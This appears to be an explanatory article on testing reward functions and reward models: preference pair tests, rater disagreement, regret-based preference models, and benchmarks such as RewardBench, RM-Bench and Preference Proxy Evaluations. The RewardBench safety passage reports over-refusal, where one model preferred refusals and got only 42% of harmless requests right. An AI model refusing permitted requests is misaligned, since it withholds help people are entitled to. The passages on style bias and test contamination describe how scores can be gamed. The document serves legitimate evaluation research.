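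In the grid world, 12 trajectories were enough, but they made 66 pairs with no labelling errors and ranged from terrible to nearly perfect. The racing preferences were noisy, and the filter's task was also harder because it had to predict the behaviour of agents that did not exist yet.

### Scoring learned rewards against a known one

The coefficient can also compare two reward functions, with one taking the person's place. Researchers do this to evaluate reward-learning methods, because a benchmark comes with a true reward that they can hide from the method and later compare with the learned one. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) compares five methods this way on simulated bodies. The paper's own method scored highest on a walking task (0.72) and a humanoid standing task (0.63), but on a running task it scored 0.60, while PEBBLE, an older method, scored 0.88.

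The scores depend on the trajectories as well as the reward. The trajectories here came from training, during which agents progress from incompetent to competent, and a pair with one early and one late trajectory is easy to rank. Scores from different sets of trajectories are therefore not comparable.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues use the coefficient as their main measure for Experience-free Autonomous Reward Specification (EARS), their method of learning a reward from imagined trajectories. EARS is meant for tasks where trying out policies is expensive or dangerous. A language model plays both a stakeholder and a facilitator, who agree on a few measurable features and guess the range of each feature's total over an episode. EARS draws its imagined trajectories at random from those ranges. The reward is a weighted sum of the features, and the answers about pairs of trajectories determine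 the weights.

EARS chooses each question to rule out as many weights as it can. For a possible pair A and B, it finds the highest and lowest values of G(A) − G(B) across all the weights that fit the answers so far. If both values are positive or both are negative, every remaining reward ranks the pair the same way, so the answer would rule out no weights. If the signs differ, the remaining rewards rank the pair differently. Among such pairs, EARS selects the one with the widest gap between the two values.

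Suppose A has 100 critical cases and 10 days of lockdown, and B has 20 cases and 60 days. One candidate reward subtracts 1 per case and 0.5 per day, which gives A -105 and B -50. Another subtracts 0.2 per case and 1 per day, which gives A -30 and B -64. A's score minus B's is -55 under the first candidate and 34 under the second, so they disagree about which outcome is better, and the gap is 89. A person's answer eliminates one of them. If A had been worse on both counts, the candidates would have agreed, and the answer could not have distinguished them. This rule assumes that answers contain no errors. For noisy answers, EARS trains ten networks and asks about the pair on which their predicted probabilities vary most.

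Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested EARS on simulators of a pandemic, insulin treatment and motorway traffic, each with two true rewards. With 2,000 noisy choices generated from the true reward, the learned rewards scored 0.73 and 0.94 for the pandemic and 0.74 and 0.71 for insulin. The researchers could not apply the true rewards directly to imagined trajectories, so they fitted a substitute to the ranking of the same 500 real trajectories that they used for scoring, which makes the scores less independent than they appear.

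The experiments in which a language model answered the questions avoid this overlap. The model worked from a description of the goals like one a careful person might write. For insulin, EARS scored 0.85 and 0.89, while a language model that wrote the reward directly from the same description scored 0.27 and 0.79. For one of the traffic rewards, EARS did worse, scoring close to 0 while the directly written reward scored 0.27. Even with a far more detailed description, EARS reached only 0.20 on that reward and 0.32 on one of the pandemic rewards. Asking for preferences helped in most cases, but it did not make up for everything missing from a description or a set of features. No people answered questions in these experiments, and it is still unknown whether people can judge imagined trajectories, some of which are physically impossible.

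The researchers scored rankings instead of trained policies partly because an episode of insulin treatment lasts 5,760 steps, and finding the best policy for such a task is infeasible. They also argue that a trained policy shows only what a reward ranks highest, while the coefficient covers the whole ranking, and that they aimed to produce aligned rewards rather than rewards that train well. The first reason is convincing. The argument about covering the whole ranking is weaker for anyone who intends to train on the reward, because training pushes a policy toward the trajectories that the reward ranks highest. The 500 test trajectories came from a policy trained on the true reward, so they probably included few of the behaviours that a flawed learned reward would encourage.

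When the true reward is known, researchers can also compare its values with those of the reward being tested, not just how the two rank outcomes. EPIC (Gleave and colleagues, 2021) removes the effects of shaping and scale from both rewards and measures how closely the remaining values correlate. STARC, by Skalse and colleagues, is a family of distances built on the same idea.

EPIC can be unreliable for learned rewards. It averages over transitions that may never occur, such as a car crossing town in an instant, and a neural network's output can be arbitrary for transitions unlike its training data. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* proposes a distance that uses an approximate model of the environment to stay near realistic transitions. In simulated physical tasks, this distance predicted the performance of trained policies significantly better than the earlier measures.

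## When the human ranking is uncertain or impossible to satisfy

A pair test treats the human ranking as correct. In the Hungry Thirsty experiments, the ranking contained no mistakes because it came from the task's own score. People are less consistent, and no choice of step rewards can reproduce some of the rankings they give.

### How often people agree

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined two large collections of ranked answers from language models. Four people judged each of about 10,000 pairs in MultiPref, and three to five people judged each of about 12,000 pairs in HelpSteer2. The paper counted a pair as diverging if people disagreed about which answer was better and at least one of them had more than a slight preference. 39% of the MultiPref pairs and 24% of the HelpSteer2 pairs diverged. People had strong preferences in opposite directions in 11% of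 all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs.

Many milder disagreements are about whether there is any difference at all. For *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), five people judged the same 120 pairs of answers. Their agreement was moderate, at 0.47 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and in 63% of the disagreements one person had called a tie while the other picked a side. When both picked a side, agreement on a similar scale averaged 0.68. (The researchers had already removed a sixth person who agreed less with the rest.)

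Agreement also depends on the question. It was close to 80% for general answers in *TaP* (2025), but in *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), two people judging which of two arguments was more persuasive agreed only 56% of the time.

Agreement between people can also fall as the outcomes get better. *The Limits of Reference-Free Speech Quality Metrics as Evaluators and Rewards* (2026) measured this for synthetic speech. Where there was a clear majority, 89% of individual listeners sided with it on an older collection full of audible faults, compared with 76% on recent commercial systems. When the researchers split the 15 listeners for each commercial pair into two random halves, the majorities of the two halves chose the same clip only 53% of the time. Agreement may also be falling for pairs of answers from the best language models.

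People also disagree with themselves. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared answers to questions they had once asked ChatGPT, then judged the same pairs again three days later without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 51 of 75 cases (68%). Even when they had first called one answer much better, the figure was only 74%, and it was 59% when they had called it slightly better. These samples are small, and some of the changes may have been to "about the same".

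Scores for single answers can be even less consistent. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found someone who had rated the same exchange, a "Hello" and a polite greeting in return, at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. In a collection of harm ratings, when the same person rated two wordings of the same request, the ratings differed by more than 30 points 17% of the time. The less consistent raters were also more lenient, so their errors do not simply cancel out, and removing these raters reversed the majority's harm verdict on 18.6% of the prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that people probably have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better, so inconsistency may be less of a problem for pair tests that use only such cases.

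### The highest score a reward model can meaningfully reach

If the answer key contains errors, a perfect reward model will score below 100%. Its score will usually still be higher than the rate at which two people agree with each other, because a mistake by either person can make them disagree.

Suppose every pair has a right answer and each person finds it with probability r, independently of the others. Two people agree when both are right or both are wrong:

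agreement = r² + (1 − r)²

If two people independently choose between two options and each picks the right one with probability r = 0.8, they agree 0.64 + 0.04 = 68% of the time. A reward model that always picked the right answer would match either person's choices 80% of the time. *TripScore* (2025) applies the three-option version of this formula (win, lose or tie) to travel plans. From 72% agreement between people, it calculates that a model that was always right would match one person's choices 84% of the time. From a model's 60% agreement with people, it estimates that the model agrees with the right answer 69% of the time.

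The formula assumes that all pairs are equally hard. At the other extreme, people agree completely on some pairs and toss a coin on the rest. To get 68% agreement, 36% of the pairs must be clear and 64% coin tosses, and then the best any model can do is 36% + 32% = 68%. The true limit lies between the two:

| Two people agree | Best possible match with one person's choices |
|---|---|
| 56% | 56–67% |
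| 68% | 68–80% |
| 74% | 74–85% |
| 80% | 80–89% |

The same arithmetic applies when one person is asked twice. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* trained a reward model that predicted 72.8% of people's strong preferences. People repeated such preferences 74% of the time when asked again, so the model may be almost as accurate as possible, or it may have about 12 percentage points left to gain.

A majority vote makes a better answer key than one person's ranking, because individual errors partly cancel. For the persuasive arguments, the average person sided with the majority 65% of the time, while a language model did so 72% of the time. A model can therefore score above the human level without anything being wrong. *TASTE* (2026), a collection of graphic designs ranked by five designers, sets a stricter limit. It counts every three-to-two vote as a coin toss, which caps accuracy at 76.7%, and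 it treats accuracy above 78% as a likely sign that test data leaked into training. That threshold is a sensible warning, but a good model could do better than chance on the close votes. The paper also advises reporting accuracy separately for unanimous, four-to-one and three-to-two pairs. This is more useful than the cap, because an error on a unanimous pair is much harder to excuse.

Engineers need repeated human judgments to estimate the limit, because reward models can stop improving before they reach it. Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, trained ten models on a well-known set of preferences, and all ten stayed below 0.74 on a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When they added four simple features, such as the answer's length and whether it was a refusal, the best model reached 0.84. Some benchmarks avoid human raters by having a program or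 another model label the pairs, which replaces human errors with different ones.

### What people judge when they watch a clip

Even a careful rater's answer can mislead a test if the test is based on a wrong assumption about how people choose. The usual assumption, built into the Bradley-Terry formula for clips, is that people tend to prefer the clip with the larger sum of rewards, called its partial return and written Σr(σ) for a clip σ.

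Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, proposed that people instead judge how far a clip departs from the best possible behaviour. They call this the clip's regret. Let V*(s) be the highest return that an agent can still get from state s on average. If actions have predictable results, the regret of a clip that starts in s₀ and ends in s_T is

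regret(σ) = V*(s₀) − (Σr(σ) + V*(s_T))

This is the best return available at the start, minus what the clip collected and the best return still available at the end. Regret then replaces the sum of rewards in the Bradley-Terry formula, and the two clips σ₁ and σ₂ swap places because less regret is better:

P(σ₁ preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−(regret(σ₂) − regret(σ₁)))

Suppose an agent is five squares from its goal, each move gives a reward of -1, and a single coin on the square behind it gives +1. In clip A, the agent takes two steps towards the goal. In clip B, it takes two steps away and picks up the coin. The best return from the start is -5, because going back for the coin adds two moves, for a reward of -2, and the coin gives only +1.

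| Clip | Sum of rewards | Best return from the last square | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, towards the goal | -2 | -3 | -5 − (-2 − 3) = 0 |
| B, away from it | -1 | -7 | -5 − (-1 − 7) = 3 |

People choose B 73% of the time if they judge by the sum of rewards, but A 95% of the time if they judge by regret. Most people would surely choose A, so this reward function would fail a test that compares the sums, even though it describes the task perfectly.

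To find out which account fits people better, Knox and colleagues taught online workers a delivery game on a grid, with a stated dollar value for everything on the map, and asked them to compare short clips. After removing workers who had misunderstood the game, they had 1,812 preferences from 50 people. They measured fit by the average of −log P for the choices people made. Lower is better, and a coin toss scores 0.69. Partial return scored 0.62 and regret 0.57, which correspond to typical probabilities of 54% and 57% for the choice a person made. Regret fits better, but neither account explains most of what people did. Among pairs of clips with the same difference in partial return, people still tended to prefer the clip that had improved the vehicle's position more.

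### Why complete episodes are safer

The two accounts give the same answer for complete episodes that start in the same state, as long as actions have predictable results. Nothing more can be earned after an episode ends, so V*(s_T) = 0 and the regret is V*(s₀) − G. For two such episodes,

regret(σ₂) − regret(σ₁) = (V*(s₀) − G(σ₂)) − (V*(s₀) − G(σ₁)) = G(σ₁) − G(σ₂)

The starting value cancels, leaving the difference in returns, so an engineer who tests on whole episodes from one starting state doesn't need to know which account is right. This usually applies to single answers to a prompt, because each answer is a whole episode, but not to clips of one or two seconds like those Christiano and colleagues showed people.

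When outcomes depend partly on chance, the accounts can disagree even about whole episodes. The general formula for regret adds up how much each action lowers the average return still possible, so it ignores luck. A person who buys a lottery ticket and wins gets a high return but still made a poor decision. Raters could reasonably rank that episode first or last, so the instructions should specify whether to judge the outcome or the decision.

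### Raters' beliefs about what happens next

Regret also assumes that the rater knows the best continuation. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, drop that assumption. In their model, people score a clip by its bootstrapped return, Σr(σ) + V(s_T), where Σr(σ) is the sum of the rewards in the clip and V(s_T) is the rater's guess, right or wrong, of what will follow.

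In their example, a robot should reach a treasure quickly on a grid that some raters may believe wraps around, so that a robot leaving on the left reappears on the right. Suppose the grid is a row of nine squares, with the robot on the second and the treasure on the eighth. One clip shows the robot taking one step left, and the other shows it taking two steps right. Each step gives a reward of −1.

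| | Believes the row ends | Believes the row wraps around |
|---|---|---|
| One step left | -1 − 7 = -8 | -1 − 2 = -3 |
| Two steps right | -2 − 4 = -6 | -2 − 4 = -6 |

The two raters want the same thing but give opposite answers. If the row actually ends, the answer key should include the second rater's answer only as a mistake. A method that learns from regret and assumes the rater's map is correct would add a further error by inferring that there must be something valuable on the left.

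Marklund and Van Roy prove that learning can separate goals from beliefs under certain conditions. Roughly, the person's preferences over endless futures must follow some reward function, and the person must judge every clip by imagining one consistent way for the world to carry on. Then, if a reward r and a guess V together reproduce all the person's choices between clips, r ranks the endless futures correctly, even if V is wrong. For testing, it is again simpler to show the whole episode, which leaves less to guess. This does not help much when the important consequences come after the episode, as with medical advice whose effects the rater never sees.

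### Teaching raters to answer differently

Researchers can also try to change how people answer. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) used the delivery game to try to get people to compare clips by either partial return or regret. Showing the relevant number beside each clip worked for both, but nobody would have that number in practice because computing it requires the true reward. Training people to calculate it themselves also worked for both.

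When people had to apply their training to a different game, only the training in partial return carried over. The researchers suspect that calculating regret and then learning new rules was too tiring. Training in regret also had less room to help, because untrained raters already matched regret more closely than the trained ones matched partial return.

Changing only the question had a smaller effect. Asking which path had "better immediate outcomes" moved people significantly towards partial return, but asking which reflected "better decision-making" did not move them significantly towards regret. In a version of the game with random tunnels, a question meant to encourage a third way of judging moved people towards regret instead. The training and wording experiments had only nine or ten people per group, so the sizes of these effects are uncertain. The results are still a good reason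 to test the exact wording on a few people before collecting a whole key, and to keep it the same afterwards.

### Rankings that no step-by-step reward can satisfy

A reward function can fail even when people agree, understand the task and answer consistently. Suppose a robot lays a fork and then a knife, each either silver (a) or steel (b). People want the cutlery to match, so they prefer both a,a and b,b to either a,b or b,a. The robot's state records only whether it has laid the fork yet.

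The reward then consists of four numbers: f_a and f_b for the two forks, and k_a and k_b for the two knives. The returns are

| Matching | Return | Mismatched | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| a,a | f_a + k_a | a,b | f_a + k_b |
| b,b | f_b + k_b | b,a | f_b + k_a |

Both columns add up to f_a + f_b + k_a + k_b, so the matching sets in the first column can't both have higher returns than both mismatched sets in the second. Discounting the second step doesn't change this, because it scales k_a and k_b equally in both columns.

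a,a beats a,b only if k_a is larger than k_b, but b,b beats b,a only if k_b is larger than k_a. The other two tests conflict in the same way over f_a and f_b. No reward can pass more than two of the four tests, so an engineer can't get above 50% by adjusting the numbers.

In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) use this pattern to prove that, in some environments, there are tasks no Markov reward can express. A Markov reward depends only on the current state, the action and perhaps the next state. The result holds for each of the three ways they specify a task: a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, and a ranking of trajectories. In another of their examples, a robot on a grid should always move in the same direction, whichever direction that is, but its state is only its position.

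Including which fork is on the table in the state description solves the cutlery problem. The reward function can then give 1 for a knife that matches the fork and 0 for one that doesn't, which passes all four tests. So a failed test may mean that the state description leaves out something people care about, rather than that the reward values are wrong. A reward model that reads a whole answer at once avoids this particular problem because its input includes both the beginning and the end.

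Engineers can check whether any reward function satisfies the rankings before they start adjusting numbers. Each ranked pair of trajectories requires one sum of rewards to be larger than another, which is a linear inequality. Abel and colleagues show that, for environments with finitely many states and actions, linear programming, a standard method for solving such systems, can find a reward that satisfies every inequality or show that none exists in a reasonable time. If none exists, the engineer should also check the rankings for a cycle, with A above B, B above C and C above A. Adding information to the state cannot fix a cycle, because no three numbers can be ordered that way.

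### When groups of people disagree

Majority preferences can form a circle even when every person is consistent. If one person ranks three answers A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B, then two of the three people prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. A key made from majority votes can therefore be impossible to satisfy even when each person's own ranking can be satisfied.

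Most disagreements about language model answers come down to taste. Zhang and colleagues sorted samples of diverging pairs by cause, often finding several causes for one pair. Length was a factor in 38% of the sampled pairs from MultiPref and 44% of those from HelpSteer2, formatting in 20% and 32%, vague prompts in 20% and 22%, and errors in the answers in 14% and 24%. When people disagree over taste, majority voting treats the minority's preference as a mistake.

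*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) describes how the standard method fits a single reward to everyone's pooled choices, even though each person has their own scores for the answers. If 60 people firmly prefer a short answer and 40 firmly prefer a long one, the best-fitting Bradley-Terry scores differ by 0.4. They would also differ by 0.4 if all 100 people were nearly indifferent and chose the short answer 60% of the time.

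In practice, the gap between a reward model's scores for two answers may not be small even when people disagree about which is better. Zhang and colleagues trained a reward model on HelpSteer2's combined ratings, which run from 1 to 5. Its scores for the two answers differed by 1.57 points on average when people agreed on the better one, and by 1.34 points when they had strong preferences in opposite directions. Training on each person's separate ratings did not solve the problem, but a reward model that predicts a range of scores for each answer was clearly better at telling disputed pairs from agreed ones.

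A test can keep only the pairs on which people agree. The original release of HelpSteer2 left out pairs with high disagreement, and *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* kept only the 291 strong preferences out of 821 judgments. If a reward model fails on such a pair, the failure is unlikely to come from an error in the human ranking. But the remaining pairs are easier, and the discarded ones include important questions. In MultiPref, disagreements about safety contributed to 16% of the diverging pairs, and disagreements about how to refuse contributed to 20%. A reward model could score perfectly on the consensus pairs even if its rankings matched the same group's on every disputed refusal.

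The alternative is to keep a separate key for each group and report a score for each. This shows whose preferences the reward follows, which a pooled score can hide even when it is very stable. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), a study of advertising in chatbot answers, overall preferences from random halves of the data matched almost perfectly (0.97), but that doesn't show how many people the overall preference suits. Separate keys need more raters, and they make sense only if the groups disagree about values rather than about what the question means. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that one person may read "helpful" as informative and another as emotionally supportive. Both can be perfectly consistent, and a clearer question would fix that disagreement.

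A reward computed only from the prompt and the answer cannot pass two answer keys that rank the same pair in opposite ways. As with the cutlery, information is missing, in this case who is asking. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* adds it by scoring each answer together with stored facts about the user, and each person judged answers to their own questions. Existing reward models given the same facts predicted 59% of the strong preferences, compared with 72.8% for the model trained to use them. If a developer has to give everyone the same reward, separate keys will show which group loses out, but someone still has to decide whether that is acceptable.

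## Test sets for reward models of language

Developers often use a reward model that someone else has trained. Public test sets help them choose between candidates by scoring each one on the same pairs. Their builders avoid much of the disagreement between raters by picking pairs in which one answer is worse for a reason anyone can check, such as a bug or a false statement.

### RewardBench and its replacement

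Before 2024, developers usually tested reward models on held-out pairs from older preference collections. Disagreement between raters limited accuracy on these pairs to 60–70%, and several newer collections had no test pairs. *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) introduced the first general benchmark for reward models. Each of its 2,985 items is a prompt with a preferred and a rejected answer. A model's score is the share of items where it rates the preferred answer higher, so random guessing gives 50%.

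| Section | Items | Preferred answer | Rejected answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 358 | from a strong model, or highly rated | from a weaker model, or poorly rated |
| Chat Hard | 456 | follows the instruction | often well written, but off the instruction |
| Safety | 740 | refuses a dangerous request, or answers a harmless one that sounds dangerous | does the opposite |
| Reasoning | 1,431 | correct code or maths | code with a bug, or a wrong solution |

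The overall score also included the older preference collections, at half weight.

The safety section needs both dangerous requests and harmless ones that sound dangerous, because a reward model that always preferred refusals would rank the responses to every dangerous request correctly. Qwen1.5-14B-Chat tended to prefer refusals, and was correct on 93% of the dangerous requests but only 42% of the harmless ones. UltraRM-13B tended to prefer answers that complied, and was correct on 18% of the dangerous requests and 95% of the harmless ones.

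Starling-RM-34B got 97% on the ordinary chat items but only 31% on a set of Chat Hard items whose rejected answer responds to a similar but different prompt. Random guessing would get 50%, so the model systematically scored the wrong answer higher.

The best RewardBench score in June 2024 was ArmoRM's 89.0. A year later, *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng et al., 2025) listed a model at 95.1. It listed ArmoRM at 90.4, so a small part of the rise may come from a change in the scoring method. But by then, among 31 leading open models, those scoring above 90 did not consistently do better on seven newer benchmarks than those near 80. Of the top 20, 16 shared a base model or had very similar training data. In several papers, researchers also doubted that the scores predicted how well a trained policy would perform.

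### Inside RewardBench 2

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) replaced the first version with 1,865 new items in six domains. About 70% of the prompts come from unpublished conversations between people and chatbots. In five of the domains, each prompt has one right answer and three wrong ones, and the reward model must give the right one the highest score. Random guessing would be correct 25% of the time in these domains.

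| Domain | Prompts | Fault in the wrong answers | How the builders checked | Top model's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | false statements | two language models had to agree; people checked samples | 84.6 |
| Precise instructions | 160 | break a rule such as "Answer without the letter u" | a program tested the rule; people checked every item | 66.3 |
| Maths | 183 | wrong result | majority vote among models' answers; people checked every item | 77.6 |
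| Safety | 450 | wrongly comply with a request | GPT-4o applied written criteria; people checked every item | 96.7 |
| Focus | 495 | respond to a slightly different prompt | people checked the method, not each item | 98.4 |
| Ties | 102 | wrong, where several other answers are right | people wrote and checked the items, with help from AI | 81.2 |

For factuality, language models answered some prompts normally and others under an instruction to include subtle errors. One wrong answer about cricket included an invented "bat-smacking bonus" for hitting sixes. GPT-4o sorted the answers into accurate and inaccurate, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet then had to pick the accurate one out of four. The researchers discarded the roughly 30% of items on which the two models disagreed. This removes many labelling errors, but it probably also removes some of the hardest items, and it doesn't catch mistakes that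 both models made.

In the precise instructions domain, all four answers to a prompt came from the same language model, so that differences in general quality wouldn't reveal the right one. For maths, several models each made five attempts at a problem, and the most common result became the provisional solution. For focus, a language model altered the prompt slightly, and answers to the altered prompt served as the wrong ones. For example, a question about the reasons for and against using the atomic bomb in 1945 became one about the bombings' environmental effects.

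The safety domain leaves out several types of request where people disagree about what a model should do. A score of 96.7 therefore shows that a reward model handles fairly clear cases well, but it is little evidence of how the model handles disputed refusals like those in MultiPref.

Malik and colleagues also found that reward models slightly favour text from the language model they are based on. They used answers from 20 different models so that no family of reward models would have a large advantage.

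The ties domain covers questions like "Name a color of the rainbow", which has seven right answers. A reward model gets credit if every right answer scores higher than every wrong one, and further credit if the gap between right and wrong answers is larger than the gap between the highest and lowest right answers. Suppose it gives "red" 8 points, "green" 4.5 and "black" 4. Both right answers beat the wrong one, so pairwise accuracy is perfect, but red leads green by 3.5 points while green leads black by only 0.5. Training on these scores would reward choosing "red" over "green" far more than choosing "green" over a wrong answer.

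The overall score is the unweighted average of the six domains, so one item on precise instructions counts about three times as much as one on focus. In the ranking by Malik and colleagues, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B came first with 84.1. Precise instructions were the hardest domain for most models, and 14 of the 21 models in the main table scored below 50% on it. General-purpose language models acting as judges did well in some domains. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 79.5 overall and beat Skywork's model on maths by 89.8 to 77.6, but it lost on focus by 80.5 to 98.4. The ranking covers models available in 2025, and current ones would probably score higher.

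Models scored about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on the first version, partly because the format changed. In RewardBench 2, a reward model gets a prompt right only if it ranks the right answer above all three wrong ones, so the same model can score much lower than it would on single pairs. Suppose a model ranks 90% of all the pairs of right and wrong answers correctly. If its errors all fall on different prompts, it gets 30% of the prompts wrong and scores 70%. If they fall three at a time on the same prompts, it scores 90%.

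### Human votes and program-checked answers

For much of RewardBench 2, people only confirm a decision that a program, a majority vote or another model has already made. Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, had avoided using language models as judges because the judges' biases can affect the answer key. Their benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations, has two parts with different answer keys.

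The first part contains 16,038 pairs of answers judged by 6,120 people on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors enter a prompt and vote for the better of two anonymous models' answers. The second part uses 2,555 prompts from existing tests of general knowledge, maths, science, coding and instruction following. For each prompt, one of four language models wrote 32 answers, and a program marked each of them right or wrong. The researchers then drew five pairs from each set, with one right and one wrong answer in each pair. They mostly left out prompts on which fewer than 10% or more than 90% of the answers were right, partly because a rare right answer might be a lucky guess with nonsensical reasoning.

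Human votes test whether a reward model shares people's preferences, including those about tone, length and layout, but they can't expose an error that the voters missed. Labels set by a program can catch such errors, but muddled answers are marked good if the final result is right. Malik and colleagues chose checkable answers for RewardBench 2 because labels based on votes turn subjective preferences into a target.

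The choice of answer key can change which model scores higher. Liu, Zeng and colleagues compared GPT-4o with J1-Llama-70B, a generative reward model, which writes its verdict as text instead of outputting a score. GPT-4o agreed with slightly more of the human votes (67.7% against 66.3%), but J1 picked the correct answer more often (72.9% against 67.1%).

Athene-RM-70B, which Frick helped develop, was the best conventional reward model that Frick and colleagues tested. It agreed with 66.6% of the votes. That is low compared with the scores on RewardBench, but a single vote is a noisy measure of which answer is better. On the program-checked pairs, Athene averaged 69%, and a baseline that favours verbose answers averaged 46%. The baseline got only 31% on coding, which means the more verbose program was usually the wrong one.

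### Substance against style

People who vote on answers respond to presentation as well as content, and a reward model can learn to give presentation more weight than content. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) measured how strongly style affects the scores. In its opening example, a reward model gave 4.48 points to a correct statement that Schrödinger's cat illustrates quantum superposition. Changing "superposition" to "entanglement" makes the statement false, but the score fell only to 4.47. A longer version of the false statement got 4.66.

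RM-Bench has more than 1,300 prompts in chat, code, maths and safety. GPT-4o wrote nearly all the answers, both right and wrong, so a reward model can't succeed merely by recognising the stronger author. (An uncensored model wrote the harmful ones.) Programs checked the code and maths, and people checked the facts in the chat answers. Every answer exists in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with Markdown formatting such as headings and lists. With three versions of the right answer and three of the wrong one, each prompt gives nine pairs:

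| Right answer | Wrong: short | Wrong: detailed | Wrong: detailed and formatted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | normal | hard | hard |
| Detailed | easy | normal | hard |
| Detailed and formatted | easy | easy | normal |

In the hard pairs, the wrong answer has the more elaborate style. The method depends on GPT-4o shortening a wrong answer without dropping its error.

Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B had the best average accuracy in 2024, at 70.1%. It got 89.0% of the easy pairs right, 74.7% of the normal ones and 46.6% of the hard ones. Its accuracy was only 28.4% on hard maths pairs and 30.7% on hard code pairs.

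Skywork's reward model was not guessing on the hard pairs, although Liu, Yao and colleagues compare the hard scores with random guessing. A model that judged only style, and always preferred the more elaborate answer, would get 100% of the easy pairs, 50% of the normal ones and none of the hard ones. Skywork's model recognised the better content about three times in four when the styles matched, but a difference in style often outweighed the content. The gap between the easy and hard scores measures the strength of this effect, which the average hides. SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct had the opposite gap, with 57.5% of the easy pairs and 69.4% of the hard ones, so it favoured plainer answers.

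Average scores on RM-Bench have since risen. By July 2025, Liu, Zeng and colleagues listed a generative reward model at 83.9%.

### Long answers

The older test sets mostly contain answers of a few hundred words at most. *Long-form RewardBench* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2026) contains answers that average about 3,000 tokens, or more than 2,000 words. They cover general questions, questions about retrieved documents, chat, writing and maths. For maths, a rule-based check against the known solution determines which of two answers is right. For the other tasks, GPT-4o writes criteria for the prompt and scores four answers against them, and Gemini 2.5 Pro then confirms that the preferred answer beats each of the other three.

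The top four models, which included a small Skywork reward model (74.9), GPT-4.1 (74.6) and Claude Opus 4 (74.4), finished within half a point of each other. Huang and colleagues conclude that current reward models still judge long answers poorly, but the test's answer key is open to question. GPT-4o had helped to label four of the tasks, yet when tested on them with a different procedure, in which it saw all four answers and chose one, it picked the preferred answer only 47% to 60% of the time.

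The preferred answers are also longer on average in all five tasks. For general questions they average 1,463 tokens, against 1,013 for the rejected ones. A reward model that favours length therefore has an advantage here that it wouldn't have on RM-Bench. Huang and colleagues reasonably reply that detail is part of the quality of a long answer, but the test can't distinguish a preference for useful detail from a preference for length.

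Scores for generative models depend heavily on how a benchmark treats ties. These models often give several answers the same rating when they rate each one separately, and the benchmark by Huang and colleagues counts an item as wrong if a rejected answer ties with the preferred one. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 73.6 on it when choosing among the answers but 40.8 when rating them one by one. RewardBench 2 gives half credit for a two-way tie at the top, so ratings-based scores from the two benchmarks aren't comparable.

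A second test used more tightly controlled pairs. Gemini 2.5 wrote answers of 1,000 to 8,000 tokens, and the researchers made two copies of each. They inserted false or harmful statements into one copy, and similar but true or harmless statements at the same places in the other. GPT-4o was generally worse at telling the copies apart when the answers were longer, even though longer answers had more insertions. It also did worse when the error was in the middle. An 8B Skywork reward model handled length better, but was more accurate when the error came near the end. A test set of short answers would not reveal these effects of length and position.

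### Individual preferences, agents and images

*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) contains 2,830 pairs of answers in which the better answer depends on who is asking. Each question, on arts, lifestyle or society, comes with the user's past questions and a list of points the user wanted covered. Gemini 3 Flash wrote a preferred answer that covers the points and a rejected answer that avoids them. Five people shared the work of rating the answers from 1 to 5, and the researchers had faulty answers rewritten. The preferred answers averaged about 4.9 for meeting the user's wishes and the rejected ones about 1.5, while both kinds averaged at least 4.3 for accuracy, relevance and helpfulness.

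The most accurate judge was Gemini 3 Flash itself, which was right 72% to 76% of the time, depending on the topic. Ma, Gao and colleagues take this as evidence that reward models have difficulty predicting personal preferences. But the main results come from tests that left out the user's history, because adding it in raw form made standard reward models less accurate. Without that history, a model can only judge which answer would suit people in general.

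The scores were still well above 50%, which the researchers attributed to an overlap between what individual users want and what most people want. The rejected answers were also somewhat less helpful, averaging 4.3 to 4.6, compared with 4.9 to 5.0 for the preferred ones. The overall score therefore measures how often the generally better answer is also the one the user wanted, and a reward model could raise it without learning anything about individual users.

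Other test sets cover more than written answers. Malik and colleagues list several for models that handle images and one for web agents, *AgentRewardBench* (2025). *AgentRewardBench* evaluates automatic judges of an agent's whole trajectory through a website. It is closer to the driving examples because the judge has to assess a sequence of actions.

### Contamination

Developers may train on public test pairs, perhaps by accident, because people copy pairs from one public collection into another. Developers can also tune a model to a test by trying many versions and releasing the one with the highest score. A milder problem affected the older collections in RewardBench. UltraRM-13B and some other high-scoring models had been trained on other pairs from the same collections, so the test pairs resembled their training data.

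RewardBench took many of its prompts from well-known tests of language models, and RM-Bench draws on much the same pool. If developers also use those tests to evaluate a policy trained with the reward model, good results on both may partly reflect the shared prompts. Malik and colleagues therefore made sure that none of their prompts overlapped with 20 widely used evaluations. The program-checked part of Preference Proxy Evaluations reuses prompts from popular tests. Frick and colleagues acknowledge that leakage is a real possibility, and point out that they can collect new votes for the other part at any time.

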